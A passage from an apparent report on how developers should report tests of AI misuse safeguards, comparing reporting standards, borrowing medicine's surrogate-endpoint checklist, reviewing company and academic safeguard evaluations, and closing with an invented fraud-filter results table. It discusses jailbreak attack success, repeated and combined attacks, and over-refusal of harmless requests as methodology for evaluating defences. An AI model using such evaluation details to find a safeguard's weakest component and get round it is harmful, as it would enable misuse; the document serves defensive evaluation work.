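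| Standard | What it covers | Most useful requirement for judging a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Trial guidelines | Randomised trials with people | One primary outcome, fixed before the trial |
| AISI | Evidence that safeguards meet a requirement | State the attackers and the assumptions |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Tests of attacks on models | Send plain requests with the same number of attempts |
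| STREAM | Company reports on chemical and biological tests | State which safety measures were active |
| FAR.AI | Minimum resistance to known attacks | Test combinations of attacks |
| GovAI | Safeguards against biological misuse | Separate results for each way of offering the model |

The standards differ on whether to combine results into a total score. GovAI sketches how evaluators might group results into "safeguard levels" to help them judge whether a service is adequate against a given type of attacker. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a single indicator can hide what each factor contributes. A level may be unavoidable when someone has to approve or reject a release, but publishing the components beside it takes almost no extra work.

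### Medicine's standard for proxies

Medicine has a reporting standard for trials whose main result is a proxy for the target outcome, the one that matters directly to patients and doctors. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (2024), by Manyara, Davies and colleagues, extends CONSORT, a widely used checklist for randomised trials, by modifying nine items and adding two. The main concerns behind the standard also apply to safeguards.

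| Issue in medical trials | Equivalent in a safeguard report |
|---|---|
| The proxy substitutes for a target outcome, such as death from any cause | Harmful answers substitute for completed harmful tasks |
| Researchers use a proxy to save time, participants or money, or for ethical or practical reasons | The developer states which reason applies |
| The proxy makes the treatment's true effect less certain | The margin of error for attack success is not a margin of error for misuse |
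| The trial may give too little information about the treatment's harms | The developer reports refused harmless requests and any evidence of displacement |

A developer that used a proxy to save time, as it might for fraud, can promise to measure the outcome later. If measuring the outcome would be unethical, as with biological weapons, the report should make clear that no later result will show whether the safeguard reduces misuse.

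Trials that use proxies can be shorter and smaller, which makes them less likely to reveal rare or delayed side effects. This is especially a concern for safeguard tests made of prompts, which are even shorter and can't detect displacement.

### Published reports compared with the list

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three company reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The companies published them before the standard existed, so leaving out an item didn't break a commitment. Two examples from *STREAM (ChemBio)* show why outsiders need details of the method. In its report on o3, OpenAI changed a published laboratory test from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but a new format can move scores by many points, so readers need the details before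 they compare results. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 describes a controlled trial of AI help with acquiring and planning bioweapons. This is closer to the outcome than any test of prompts, but it is less useful to outsiders if they can't examine the method.

Unlike the previous two examples, Luo and Han's study is a report on safeguards, and it does well on several items. It has both arms, equal numbers of queries, a baseline of plain requests, single and combined safeguards, and an explicit threat model. But it covers only attacks in a single message, so it cannot measure how well safeguards work in long conversations. Luo and Han ran their main safeguard tests on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, partly because attacks on these models often succeed. This makes differences between safeguards easier to detect, but it may also exaggerate the benefit for a model that already refuses most requests. They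 report that the safeguards also work on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They chose HarmBench's grader for its balance of quality, efficiency and earlier use, but this doesn't establish that the grader is equally accurate with each safeguard on and off.

FAR.AI's report has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Timm and colleagues tested services that people use, published counts with margins of error, had people check the grader, and reported its error rates for each model and type of harm. But outside testers can't switch off a company's safeguards, so they have no results without safeguards to compare against and can't tell a strong filter from a model that refuses on its own. Only the company, or an auditor with special access, can supply that comparison.

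### Objections to full disclosure

A detailed report might help attackers. Publishing a prompt that worked is dangerous, and even a table of results by component could reveal the weakest one. FAR.AI's leaderboard publicly shows which of four services is easiest to misuse.

Most of the list, however, is counts, definitions and comparisons, which are of little use in an attack. For the rest, *STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes that the company leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. AISI also favours outside review of the full justification and a public version redacted where necessary. Timm and colleagues similarly published shortened transcripts and sent the full ones privately to the companies concerned.

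Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that methods and results are often very opaque. Epoch AI accepts that companies may want to keep dangerous information from spreading, but doubts that this fully explains the secrecy.

The value of an auditor's statement depends on how thorough the audit was. The trial guidelines distinguish disclosing a practice, sharing its outputs, having someone verify them, and having someone repeat the work. They cite a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which other researchers reanalysed the original data. They reached the same broad conclusion 74% of the time but came close to the original numbers only 34% of the time. An auditor who only confirms that a company's code runs would miss such disagreement, so auditors should also try other reasonable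 choices of grader and attempt limit. They should disclose any payment or free access they receive from the company, as the guidelines recommend for researchers.

The other objection is the time and money a report requires. Some items take almost no extra work, since a developer that ran a test already knows its counts, its definition of success and what it left out. Adding an unprotected arm roughly doubles the number of model calls. Experts need about 67 hours to label 800 answers at five minutes each. Trials with people can cost millions of dollars, and it would be unreasonable to demand one for every new filter.

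The trial guidelines acknowledge that some teams will struggle to meet all 33 requirements, but caution against meeting only some of them, because strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, perfect randomisation can't correct for measuring the wrong outcome. The guidelines propose templates and calculators to make compliance easier, and both STREAM and AISI already provide templates. A sensible compromise would be to always require the easy items, and to require the more demanding ones when a decision to release a dangerous model depends on the safeguard.

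### Which practices have evidence behind them

Experiments have shown that leaving out several items on the list changed a result: the unprotected arm, harmless requests, separate credit for filters, the number of attempts, and checks on the grader. The experiments establish that these errors are real, but not that companies would make better decisions if they published the missing figures.

Other items rest on experience in different fields. The practice of fixing the outcome in advance comes from medicine and the social sciences. The trial guidelines also cite evidence that academic journals that require data sharing publish more reproducible results, but this may not carry over to companies under commercial pressure. The method for checking whether changes in a proxy predict changes in an outcome has worked on product data but has not yet been tried on misuse. Using auditors' statements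 in place of public detail is, so far, mainly a recommendation.

The standards state their own limits. The trial guidelines acknowledge that nobody has tested whether following them improves research. GovAI's report has not been through formal peer review. Nguyen and colleagues describe their proposals as a protocol for reporting and checking tests, not a validated measure of real harm. They also don't claim to have every record they recommend for their own study.

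### A model results table

In this invented example, a company adds a filter against investment fraud to its chat app. Fraud investigators write 400 harmful requests in English, and the company sends each one with the filter off and with it on. Before the test, the company publishes its main measure, which is the number of requests that get a useful answer on a single attempt, as judged by experts who don't know whether the filter was on. In a second test with 20 attempts per request, an automatic grader picks out possible successes and the experts confirm them.

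| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: completed frauds | Not measured | Not measured |
| Main proxy: useful answer on one attempt | 120 of 400 | 36 of 400 |
| Confirmed useful answer within 20 attempts | 260 of 400 | 150 of 400 |
| Harmful requests blocked by the filter, one attempt | – | 220 of 400 |
| Harmful requests refused by the model, one attempt | 250 of 400 | 130 of 400 |
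| Ordinary harmless requests refused | 5 of 500 | 10 of 500 |
| Harmless questions about fraud refused | 40 of 500 | 115 of 500 |
| Harmful answers the grader missed | 9 of 120 | 6 of 36 |
| Harmless results the grader wrongly flagged | 6 of 280 | 2 of 364 |
| Median time for a tester to get ten useful answers | 2 hours | 11 hours |
| Testers who failed within 40 hours | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Past fraud filters with a measured effect on completed fraud | None | None |
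| Not tested | Bans, other languages, displacement | Bans, other languages, displacement |

On a single attempt, 88 requests succeeded only with the filter off, and 4 succeeded only with it on because the model's answers vary. Successes therefore fell by 84, which lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17 to 25). The filter blocked 220 requests, but only 86 of them had succeeded without it. The number of requests that succeeded fell by 70% on one attempt and by 42% within 20 attempts. The 42% figure is less certain because the experts never saw harmful answers that the grader missed.

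The grader would have counted 117 successes with the filter off and 32 with it on, a fall of 85 instead of 84. Its errors happened to nearly cancel, although it missed 8% of the harmful answers in one arm and 17% in the other. The filter also nearly tripled refusals of harmless questions about fraud, some of which may come from people trying to avoid being cheated.

The company can claim that, when each of these 400 requests was tried once, adding the filter to the app cut the number that got a useful answer from 120 to 36. This result doesn't show how much fraud the filter prevented, if any.
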